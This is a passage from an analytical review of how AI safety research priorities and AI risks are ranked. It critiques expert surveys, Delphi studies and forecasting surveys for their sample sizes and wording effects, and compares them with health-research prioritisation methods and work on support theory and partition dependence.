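O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge most of the main weaknesses. They had hoped for more replies, and suspect that the many machine learning academics among the respondents skewed the results towards topics popular in that field. They also accept that a limit of $10 million over two years puts long-term research at a disadvantage, but defend it as useful to funders who must decide soon. They ask readers to treat the results as "directional" and as one piece of evidence among many.

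This request is sensible, and some comparisons do support a directional reading. The safest are between areas in the same category, because largely the same people rated all of them and differences in how generously they rate mostly cancel out. For example, ten people rated two ways of supervising AI systems too capable for humans to check directly. They rated *debate*, in which AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge, higher (14.35) than training one AI system on feedback from another (8.68).

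Comparisons between broad categories are less safe, but they use more ratings. The five areas in the science of evaluation and the seven in hardware and infrastructure security had almost the same average importance (4.09 and 3.98), but the evaluation areas had higher average tractability (4.04 compared with 3.38). Fourteen to 16 people rated each evaluation area, and six or seven rated each hardware area. If the two groups used the scale in similar ways, a small grant would plausibly achieve more in evaluation than in hardware security.

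Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area 4 or more on both measures. The team regards this as a strong signal, but it is compatible with considerable pessimism about most areas. Each person rated about ten areas, and someone with a 35% chance of rating each area that highly, independently of the others, would have about a 99% chance of doing so at least once.

One of the recommendations also fits the scores poorly. O'Brien and colleagues advise funders to support "scalable oversight tools" immediately, but the highest-ranked area in the survey's category of that name came 32nd. They may have meant tools for monitoring agents, which ranked fourth but belong to a different category.

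### How many raters a stable ranking needs

Researchers in global health have used similar questionnaires for much longer. Under a method from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI), specialists judge each research idea by several criteria, such as whether a study could answer the question ethically and how much disease the result could prevent. They answer yes, no or not sure, or leave a blank if they know too little.

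Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, tested how many people such a ranking needs. They took the answers of 91 people who had scored 205 ideas about the health of newborn babies. For each of various group sizes, they drew 1,000 random groups from the 91, allowing the same person to appear more than once in a group, and ranked the ideas again using only that group's answers. They then counted how many of the original top 20 ideas stayed in the top 20, where a random ranking would keep about two.

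| People in the group | Typical number of the top 20 retained |
|---|---|
| 15 | 12 |
| 55 | 15 |
| 90 | 16 |

Adding people beyond 55 brought little improvement. The ranking of all 205 ideas settled slightly sooner, and the ranking from a group of 45 typically had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from all 91.

The AI survey had 53 respondents, but it fails this test because only about five people rated each area, whereas everyone in the health exercise received all 205 ideas. Even the smallest group that Yoshida and colleagues tried was three times as large as the group rating each AI area, and using it changed eight of the top 20 places. The comparison is only approximate, because the two surveys used different questions and scales, but it gives little reason to trust the exact order of the AI list.

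Surveying more people of the same kind also cannot show what different people would have chosen. In the health exercise, scorers in low- and middle-income countries gave a median score of 72 out of 100, while those in high-income countries gave 57. If each group had rated only its own category of research, as could easily happen in the AI survey, a reader would have mistaken this gap for a difference between the categories. When researchers and other participants made separate lists, only ten of their top 20 ideas were the same.

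Health exercises usually get more replies as well. The seventh part of *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* reviews the first 50 exercises and reports typical response rates between 30% and 70%, but still cautions that the people who declined might have answered differently. A later exercise with 42 scorers, *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, reports 95% confidence intervals for its scores. Other surveys could easily do the same, which would let readers see which differences are too small to matter.

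### A rival exercise on AI security

In July 2026, twelve authors, most of them from the AI security company Irregular and the policy research organisation RAND, published a ranking with a different design. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, started with 60 projects based on five interviews. Fourteen people at a workshop proposed more, and the organisers merged duplicates to leave 68. The participants rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other specialists then rated the effort it would take, and two researchers searched public sources for existing work. The team combined the results as follows:

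cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Unlike the 2025 survey, this one includes policy as well as engineering and counts existing work directly. The formula assumes that all efforts on a project, including the new one, contribute equally. If there were nine existing efforts, a new one would get credit for a tenth of the project's value. This average overstates the new effort's marginal contribution if returns diminish. The count also treats a small nonprofit and a large government programme as equal, and misses secret work.

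The team converted the importance ratings from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to reflect the wording of the scoring guide. If raters followed the guide closely, the new numbers show how much more important one project is than another, which the promise score does not. But a 5 now counts ten times as much as a 4, so a few enthusiastic raters can decide the result.

The project ranked first for importance was a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging American AI. Its published average of 46.89 is possible only if nine people rated it and gave four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. If one of the 5s had been a 4, the average would have dropped to 36.89 and the project would have ranked seventh. Without the conversion, it would have averaged 4.00. The second-place project, sharing government intelligence about threats with AI companies, would have averaged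 about 4.33 and ranked above it.

Importance and cost-effectiveness gave very different rankings. Of the 20 projects with published scores, an online collection of security guidance had the highest cost-effectiveness (2.29) but the lowest importance. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance but had a cost-effectiveness of 0.02. Importance varies by a factor of about five across the 20 projects, while effort multiplied by existing work varies by a factor of several hundred. The cost-effectiveness ranking therefore mainly reflects how easy and uncrowded the projects are, and it depends heavily on the seven people who judged effort.

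Gekker and colleagues count two projects in the top ten on both measures, a way to audit the security of AI companies and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. By their own scores, however, the framework was eleventh for importance. The paper discloses that Irregular, which sells security assessments and audits, could profit if people follow the paper's recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The workshop participants supplied the importance ratings, so the organisers' interests would mostly have affected the results through the starting list and the scoring method.

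Both AI surveys found that confidential computing is important but difficult, which is more persuasive than either result alone. However, the surveys are not fully independent, because Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, advised on the 2025 survey and co-wrote the 2026 paper. The surveys can't be compared on auditing, because too few people rated it in 2025 for it to receive a score.

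## Delphi studies that rank risks

The 53 people who rated AI research areas for O'Brien and colleagues answered only once, whereas a Delphi study has several rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early experiment with the method in 1963. It usually works like this:

1. The organisers choose a panel and send everyone the same questions.
2. Each panellist answers alone and gives reasons. The others never learn who gave which answer.
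3. The organisers send everyone the reasons and the distribution of answers, for example as a chart of how many people chose each rating.
4. Each panellist answers again, and may keep or change her earlier answer.
5. The organisers repeat steps 3 and 4 until they reach a stopping point. They may fix the number of rounds in advance, stop when the answers hardly change, or stop when enough of the panel agrees.

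If the organisers wait for agreement, they may keep asking until the dissenters give up. A fixed number of rounds avoids this, but the study may end while people are still changing their minds.

### Why answers converge

The best reason for answers to converge is that panellists learn from each other. If one panellist reports that a safeguard has already failed in a laboratory, the others have good reason to raise their estimates of the danger. Panellists may also discover that they had understood the question differently.

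Answers can also converge because people conform. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi method reduces both conformity and the influence of status. The claim about status is easier to believe, because the answers are anonymous. But a panellist can still see from the chart that few others agree with her, and may move towards the middle because she assumes the majority is right. This makes the panel look more certain even though nobody has learned anything about the risk.

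A third possibility is that dissenters leave. Suppose seven panellists put the chance of a disaster at 10% and three put it at 60%, for an average of 25%. If the three get tired of defending their estimates and skip the next round, the average falls to 10% and the remaining panellists all agree, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Organisers can check for selective dropout by comparing the first answers of those who left with the first answers of those who stayed. To check for conformity, they can show a random half of the panel only the reasons, and the other half both the reasons and the chart of the panel's answers. If the people who see the chart move much closer to the majority than the others do, the numbers are influencing them as well as the arguments.

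### Three rounds with 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a study that MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran with the University of Queensland. The team took 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Panellists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions.

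The team emailed people from its own database and asked participants to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people it invited in these two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form, and the team could not calculate a response rate for them. These recruits made up between a quarter and two fifths of the panel, depending on whether "completed" means all three rounds or only one. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be unusually worried about them. The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were from North America or Europe.

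The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 participants, 214 (79%) finished all three. Dropout on this scale could change the order of risks with similar ratings, but it is unlikely to make a small risk look large. For example, if four fifths of a risk's raters stayed and gave an average probability of 21.5%, and the rest would have said 10%, including everyone would lower the average only to about 19%.

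Panellists rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm of another kind, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. They rated each risk under two scenarios. In *business as usual*, companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts, which the team deliberately left undefined.

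Between rounds, the team sent panellists the written comments, a summary and charts of the ratings. In one example, about AI systems that pursue their own goals, an AI system had written the summary, and there were 12 comments under "reasoning", although 125 panellists had claimed expertise in that risk. Panellists therefore saw far more ratings than reasons, which makes it harder to attribute any convergence to good arguments. The team also pre-filled each person's previous answers, so keeping an answer took less effort than changing it. This probably reduced conformity, but it may also have reduced learning.

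The team published its data, but the paper gives no figure for how far the answers moved between rounds. The comments show that some panellists changed their minds. One agreed with others and raised the vulnerability of education to failures among interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly". Another raised several ratings even though the rest of the panel had rated them low. A third wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The team selected these comments partly for their clarity and variety, so they can't show which response was most common.

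The team defined consensus only for questions about who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for addressing it. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median, and most had to be exactly on it (the paper sets this second threshold at 60%, and its supplement at 50%). The team set no threshold for severity, and panellists continued to disagree sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

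### The leading risks

These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Panellists with expertise | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
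| Centralisation of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether any harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems.

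Two risks can have the same average severity but very different chances of catastrophe. Suppose one risk has an even chance of causing substantial harm (level 3) or severe harm (level 4), and another has an even chance of causing minor harm (level 2) or a catastrophe (level 5). Both average 3.5, but only the second could kill more than a million people.

This affects the ranking. According to the paper, pragmatic mitigations would lower the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with conflicting goals by 8 points, to 9%. The chance under business as usual must therefore be about 17%, higher than the figure for false information. A funder who cares mainly about catastrophes would rank these two risks in the opposite order from the table.

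### Whether the order is reliable

The average severities of the top three risks are identical to two decimal places, and fifth place is only 0.05 points behind. The probabilities of catastrophe differ more, but mostly by less than their margins of error. The margin for a difference can be estimated from the published intervals, if the two sets of raters are treated as independent:

| Dangerous capabilities compared with | Difference in percentage points | Approximate 95% interval |
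|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 0.5 | −7 to 8 |
| Centralisation of power | 3.5 | −4 to 11 |
| Competitive dynamics | 4.9 | −2 to 12 |
| False information | 8.7 | 2 to 15 |

Only the last interval excludes zero, so the study gives fairly good evidence that this panel considered dangerous capabilities more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe, but little evidence about the order of the first four risks. Many people rated more than one risk, so the true intervals may be somewhat narrower.

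These margins also leave out differences between the groups of raters. Environmental harm had 34 panellists with expertise, while lack of transparency had 163, and one group may be more pessimistic than the other. A separate question avoids this problem because all 272 panellists chose from the full list, picking up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities had 21.6%, while competitive dynamics and false information were not in the top five. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but 20th for severity. The case for a high rank is strongest for weapons and the centralisation of power, because both the specialists and the whole panel ranked them highly.

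An average can also be far from most of the individual answers. The interval for dangerous capabilities implies that the answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. That would happen if, for example, 70% of raters put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other 30% put it at 60%. The average would then be 21.5%, which is not close to anyone's answer.

Some readers have mistaken this average probability for a share of the panel. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) claims that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive page on the study's own MIT website, makes a similar mistake by describing its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". Panellists gave probabilities instead of choosing a single level. An average of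 21.5% for catastrophe could mean that they all gave it that chance, or that about a fifth of them were certain of it and the rest were certain it would not happen.

### Adding the probabilities of overlapping risks

The 24 risks overlap considerably. In the paper's example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics is mainly a cause of other harms, because a company in a race may release an unsafe system that then does damage under another heading. The supplement describes the categories as designed to be mutually exclusive, but a footnote in the paper says that their creators filed each risk under its most relevant heading without treating the headings as exclusive.

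The probabilities therefore cannot simply be added. If the averages in the table are taken at face value, the chance that at least one of the five leading risks causes a catastrophe depends heavily on how they are related:

| Relationship between the five risks | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Whenever any of the others causes a catastrophe, so does dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
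| They are independent | 63% |
| No two ever cause a catastrophe in the same five years | 89.9% |

The panel did not estimate this combined chance, and the researchers advise against combining the figures, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). But in the same press release, Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, calls it "incredibly worrisome" that experts see a 10% probability of catastrophe in so many areas. There were 18 such risks under business as usual, a number that is less alarming if experts rated several of them highly because they feared the same few scenarios, such as an AI-assisted pandemic.

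Overlap between risks also makes them harder to compare. If competition is the main reason companies release dangerous systems, a treaty that slowed the race might prevent more catastrophes than a safeguard against one dangerous capability, even though competitive dynamics has the lower probability in the table.

### Objections from the panel

Some of the most useful published criticism comes from the panellists' comments. One called the question about inequality and unemployment "severely flawed". If a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion, about the threshold for a catastrophe. This could happen even in a future where most people were much better off.

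Another panellist asked whether harm meant all the damage an AI system does or only the damage beyond what would have happened without it. If an AI system for allocating kidneys contributes to 50 deaths, and the method it replaced contributed to 80, the system causes substantial harm under the first reading but saves 30 lives under the second.

The study's time frame caused a similar problem. In comments on fraud and cyberattacks, some panellists spread the $100 billion catastrophe threshold over five years and argued that current losses already exceed the resulting $20 billion a year. On this reading, catastrophe is almost certain, while someone who imagines a single enormous event may think it very unlikely. If a tenth of the raters gave 95% for this reason, they would contribute 9.5 percentage points to the average. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping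 up?* describes the threshold as deliberately high, to push respondents beyond familiar concerns, but these panellists evidently thought ordinary crime had already crossed it.

The authors accept several criticisms of this kind. After a trial, they had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already exceeded the lower figure every year. One panellist noticed that this left no category for losses between the two amounts. The authors thought another level would make the task harder without adding much precision. They also concede that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below 10%, and they call 10% a reference level, "not an objective threshold".

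This is a good answer, but elsewhere the paper uses the same figure as a threshold. It argues that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable, and concludes that much more action is needed. This case would be stronger if the panel had estimated the chance of one clearly defined event, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people.

The claim that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe is also doubtful, because one of the 24 is harm to AI systems themselves. The severity scale had no column for such harm, so the team told panellists to adapt the column on human rights. Several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The team left this risk out of its main charts and warned readers that the low rating does not mean the risk is unimportant, but it should have left the risk out of the claim about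 all 24 too.

Most of the paper's 188 authors were panellists. As with Sutherland's lists, this means that many of the people best placed to criticise the study co-wrote it.

### From a severe risk to a useful research question

The study did not cover tractability, but its website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents several quotations as expert views on the subject. Most are explanations of why a risk will persist.

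Pragmatic mitigations lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by about 10 points, to 7%, and from dangerous capabilities by the same amount, to 12%. The authors point out that the largest risks had the most room to fall and that panellists may have imagined different mitigations, so the difference between the two scenarios may not be a good measure of tractability.

Even a perfect estimate of this difference would not show where research is needed. If companies and governments could more than halve a risk with measures they already understand, the main difficulty may be persuading them to act. One panellist thought there were "very easy things" developers could do to ease the race between them, such as forming a jointly owned insurance company to police one another. If so, a funder might achieve more by paying for negotiations than for another study.

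A severe risk may also have no question that anyone knows how to answer, while a smaller one has a cheap and useful answer. Here is an invented example of two projects that each cost $1 million:

| | How can developers stop a model from helping to design a pathogen, even after someone modifies it? | Which checks show hospitals quickly that a diagnostic AI system has begun to fail? |
|---|---|---|
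| Chance of catastrophe from the risk | 20% | 5% |
| Share of that chance removed if people use the answer | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that $1 million produces the answer | 0.5% | 40% |
| Chance that people use it | 80% | 50% |
| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | 0.024 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |

The pathogen risk is four times as large, but the hospital project reduces the chance of catastrophe about four times as much. A funder who followed the ranking of risks would choose the less effective project.

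That result still assumes that nobody else would answer either question. If there is an 80% chance that hospitals would pay for the second project themselves, the expected benefit of funding it falls to 0.02 points, and the pathogen project becomes the slightly better choice. A panel that rates risks has no reason to consider what other people plan to fund.

Before using a ranking of risks to choose research, a funder would need several other judgements about each question:

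- **The size of the catastrophe.** The top category includes both a loss of $100 billion and human extinction, so two risks with the same probability may deserve very different amounts of money.
- **The effect of an answer.** Somebody has to estimate how much of the risk it would remove, and whether companies or governments would use it.
- **The cost and timing.** An answer that takes eight years cannot prevent a catastrophe in the next five, though it might prevent a later one.
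- **Effects on other risks.** Safeguards against pathogen design might reduce both weapons risks and dangerous capabilities, but the funder should count each prevented catastrophe only once.
- **The danger of the research itself.** A study of how people defeat safeguards could also teach someone to defeat them.

The authors suggest a further Delphi study in which experts would rate mitigations on effectiveness and tractability. The ratings would help a government choose between policies. A research funder would also need to know which mitigations depend on an unanswered question, since the most effective one might be a law that legislators could pass without new research.

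## Experiments and theory on wording and on the list of options

O'Brien's team and the researchers at MIT each gave all their respondents one wording and one list of options, so their results cannot show how much a different version would have changed the answers. To find out, organisers have to give different versions to random groups of similar people and compare the results.

Since 2016, AI Impacts has experimented with question wording in a series of surveys of AI researchers. Most of its questions are about when AI will reach certain abilities, not about which research to fund. But they show how much specialists' answers can change when the organisers word nearly the same question differently.

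### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

For the 2023 survey, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI research venues, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report that 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part.

One question was about *high-level machine intelligence*, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of the people asked this question saw fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of reaching that point to be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half saw fixed years and estimated the chance of reaching it within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Everyone kept the same format throughout the survey.

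The group given fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while the group given fixed years put it 34 years away. The fixed-years format had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. A respondent with a settled opinion would give matching answers in both formats. If she thinks there is an even chance within 20 years, she should write "20 years" next to 50% in one and "50%" next to 20 years in the other.

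That 17-year gap is larger than the change in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period, and the forecast moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. A reader who compared a fixed-years survey from one year with a fixed-probabilities survey from another could therefore mistake the effect of the format for a change in opinion. AI Impacts avoids this by using both formats in every survey. Even the longer of the two estimates in 2023 was below the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022, so opinion had shifted.

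### Every task and every occupation

A different random group answered a question about *full automation of labor*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, originally meant "task" to be general enough to include a whole occupation, according to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

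The researchers' forecasts put it decades later. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the two groups already held different opinions. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the wording, because other things differed too. People in the occupations group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about the hardest job just before the main question could easily lead people to give a later date. Only the tasks group read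 an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They could test whether the order of the questions contributes to it by asking a random half of the occupations group about full automation first.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This would explain the gap, but it contradicts the question's instruction to ignore adoption. Still, if people who write about forecasting read the question that way, some respondents probably did too.

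The 2024 figures come from a survey that AI Impacts carried out that December and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The answers were well over a year old by publication, and AI had advanced quickly since they were collected, so the dates are mainly of historical interest. The gap between the wordings had shrunk but was still more than half a century.

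### Support for more safety research

In one item in these surveys, the organisers asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", with five options from "much less" to "much more". They defined it as research mainly aimed at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. The share of respondents who wanted it prioritised more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. It was 72% in the latest survey, according to Portfolio.

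This is good evidence that many AI researchers think the field deserves more attention. But it doesn't show how they would rank the questions within the field, because respondents didn't compare them. Suppose seven of ten respondents want more safety research, three because of hidden goals in AI systems, two because of bias in hiring software, and two because of stolen models. The result would still be 70% if all seven cared only about bias. Respondents also didn't have to say what society should give up for this research, so "more" could mean an extra $1 million or an extra $10 billion.

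Another item in the 2023 survey presented Stuart Russell's argument that, with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". About 54% of respondents called this problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. These answers are consistent if respondents considered the problem important but not yet tractable.

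### Support theory

A theory from psychology helps to explain why answers depend on descriptions. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler propose that people judge the probability of a description of an event, not of the event itself. Each description has a certain amount of *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for description A and s(B) the support for its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

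s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory then says what happens when somebody replaces a broad description with a list of its parts. If A covers exactly the cases A₁ and A₂,

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The first inequality holds because people do not think of every case that a broad description covers, and naming the cases reminds them. The second holds because each part tends to seem more plausible when people judge it alone.

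Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. On average, students put the chance that a death had a natural cause at 58%. When students estimated the components separately, they gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%. These add up to 73%, which is 15 percentage points higher for the same set of deaths.

A similar pattern may exist among AI researchers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked one random group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. It asked another group for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause this, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. But 51% of those asked about loss of control gave it at least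 a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those asked the general question.

Support theory allows this, because it limits how much support a broad description can have but does not require that support to exceed the support for each part. The four-point gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, though, so it could be due to chance. The more informative result is that the narrower question did not get clearly lower answers.

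Examples can also lower estimates. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are more used to numbers, but nobody has shown that they are unaffected.

### Partition dependence

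Answers also depend on how the organisers divide up the options. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (1978), using reasons why a car might fail to start. Participants who saw a full list attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a list without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had attributed 39% of failures. The second group should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%, as people mostly forgot causes that were not listed. Professional mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

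In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen describe a more general tendency, *partition dependence*. They suggest that people start by giving every option an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. If there are n options, a simple way to write this is

answer = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief

where w is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found that the pull was weaker for people who knew more about the subject, but that even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible. They argue that forgotten options cannot fully explain it.

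This is a serious concern for the 2026 Delphi study, in which panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. An equal division gives catastrophe 20%. Suppose a panellist really believes that the chance is 2%, and w is one third. Her answer depends on the levels she sees:

| Levels on the form | Equal share for catastrophe | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five, as in the study | 20% | 8.0% |
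| Six, with an extra level below catastrophe | 16.7% | 6.9% |
| Six, with catastrophe split into two levels | 33.3% | 12.4% |

Splitting the top level would move her answer past 10%, the study's reference level, even though her opinion had not changed. The value of w is invented, and nobody has measured it for this panel. But such a pull would produce fairly high probabilities of catastrophe for risks as varied as weapons and overreliance on AI, and most of the study's surprising results were of this kind.

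The AI Impacts survey gives some evidence that the pull toward equal shares is moderate. Respondents divided a probability of 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave "extremely bad" an average of 9% and a median of 5%, well below an equal share of 20%. Direct questions about extinction or disempowerment got higher answers, as partition dependence predicts, because an equal split between "yes" and "no" gives each 50%. But those questions also covered a permanent loss of human power, so the broader description may explain the higher answers instead.

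### How much of this applies to ratings

Partition dependence applies most clearly when people divide a fixed total, such as 100 percentage points or a budget. In the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, respondents could give every research area 5 out of 5, so adding an area did not force them to take points from another. They might still have compared the areas with one another.

Support theory is also about probabilities, but reminding people of details could plausibly affect ratings as well. "Security of AI systems" might get a higher score for importance if its description mentioned stolen models, sabotaged data and hijacked agents. In the closest test in the AI Impacts survey, in 2023, all respondents to the item on safety research saw four examples of it, and a random half also saw one about bias in AI. The extra example made no difference to the results. The change was mild, though,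 so it is weak evidence of what would happen if one area had a vivid description and a competing area had a dull one.

The fault-tree experiment probably carries over better, because what people forget does not depend on the scale they use. AI Impacts gave 1,345 respondents a list of eleven worrying scenarios and an "other" option, which only 115 used. Three quarters of those 115 rated their own addition as deserving substantial or extreme concern. At least some of the other 1,230 probably had worries outside the list too. Some respondents to the 2025 survey suggested missing research directions, but the other respondents could not rate them.

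### What happens when organisers split a question

Some effects of the candidate list come from how responses are counted rather than from psychology, so they occur even if every participant has fixed opinions.

Suppose 20 people have one vote each. Twelve vote for a question about how to detect dangerous DNA orders, and eight for a question about laboratory accidents. The DNA question wins. Now the organisers split it into three versions, about split orders, disguised sequences and anonymous customers, and its supporters divide evenly:

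| Question | Votes before the split | Votes after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous DNA orders | 12 | 4, 4 and 4 |
| Laboratory accidents | 8 | 8 |

Laboratory accidents now ranks first, though most people still care more about DNA orders. If everyone had three votes instead, and the same twelve people gave one to each of the three DNA versions, each version would get 12 votes and the topic would take the top three places. Splitting a topic can therefore push it down the ranking or give it several top places, depending on how many votes people have.

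Votes may have been split in this way in the 2026 Delphi study, where panellists picked up to three risks that concerned them most. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, 22.1% disinformation and influence, and 21.6% the closely related loss of consensus reality. If the organisers had combined the last two, the combined risk would quite possibly have come first. Assuming everyone who picked either would have picked the combined risk, it would have fallen behind weapons and cyberattacks only if more than 16.9% of the panel had picked both, which is over three quarters of those who picked disinformation.

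When raters score each area separately, they do not have to divide a fixed number of votes, so splitting a popular topic only helps it. If "tests of dangerous abilities" would get a promise score of about 19, and the organisers split it into six areas that each score about 19, the topic can take six places in the top ten. Random error can also raise the topic's highest score. An area with only a few raters might have a standard error of about 1.4 points, as one did in the 2025 survey. If all six areas had that standard error, were equally promising and had independent errors, the highest would on average score about 1.8 points above its true value.

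O'Brien and colleagues note that six of their top ten areas concern evaluations of dangerous abilities. The six appear to be testing for weapons knowledge, for deception and for hacking; detecting hidden abilities; measuring how agents behave together; and estimating cyber threats. If they were combined into one area with the average of their ratings, it would score 4.50 × 4.25, or about 19.1, and rank third. The areas ranked 11th to 15th would then move into the top ten.

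Evaluation would still be near the top, so the split did not create its popularity. But the count of six in the top ten depends on how finely the team divided the subject as well as on what the raters thought. The share of evaluation areas that ranked highly is a fairer measure. Two of the survey's categories are about evaluation, and all eight of their scored areas reached the top 30 of 76, compared with about three expected by chance. The eight results are not independent, because many of the same people rated several areas, but they support the team's conclusion better than the top-ten count does.

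### How a new item can reorder the others

When organisers use z-scores, as Wintle and colleagues did, adding an item can also reverse the order of two others that nobody has reconsidered.

Take one rater who gives item X a score of x and item Y a score of y. Her mean is m and her standard deviation is s, so her z-scores are (x − m)/s and (y − m)/s. The mean cancels when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves (x − y)/s. Over all raters, the gap between X and Y is

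sum of (x − y)/s

The scores x and y are about the two items alone, but s depends on everything the rater scored. Here is an invented example with two raters, before and after the organisers add item W:

| | X | Y | Z | W (new) | s without W | s with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 510 | 500 | 490 | 578 | 10 | 40 |
| Rater B | 480 | 500 | 557 | 559 | 40 | 40 |

Without W, the gap is 10/10 − 20/40 = 0.5, so X leads. Adding W changes the gap to 10/40 − 20/40 = −0.25, so Y leads, even though neither rater has changed her score for X or Y. Rater A likes W so much that including it cuts her preference for X over Y to a quarter of its former weight, which is too little to outweigh B's preference for Y.

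Totals of raw scores would not have this problem, because Y leads by 1,000 to 990 whether or not W is on the list. Average ranks can have it, because an item that someone ranks between X and Y widens the gap between them by one place on that person's list.

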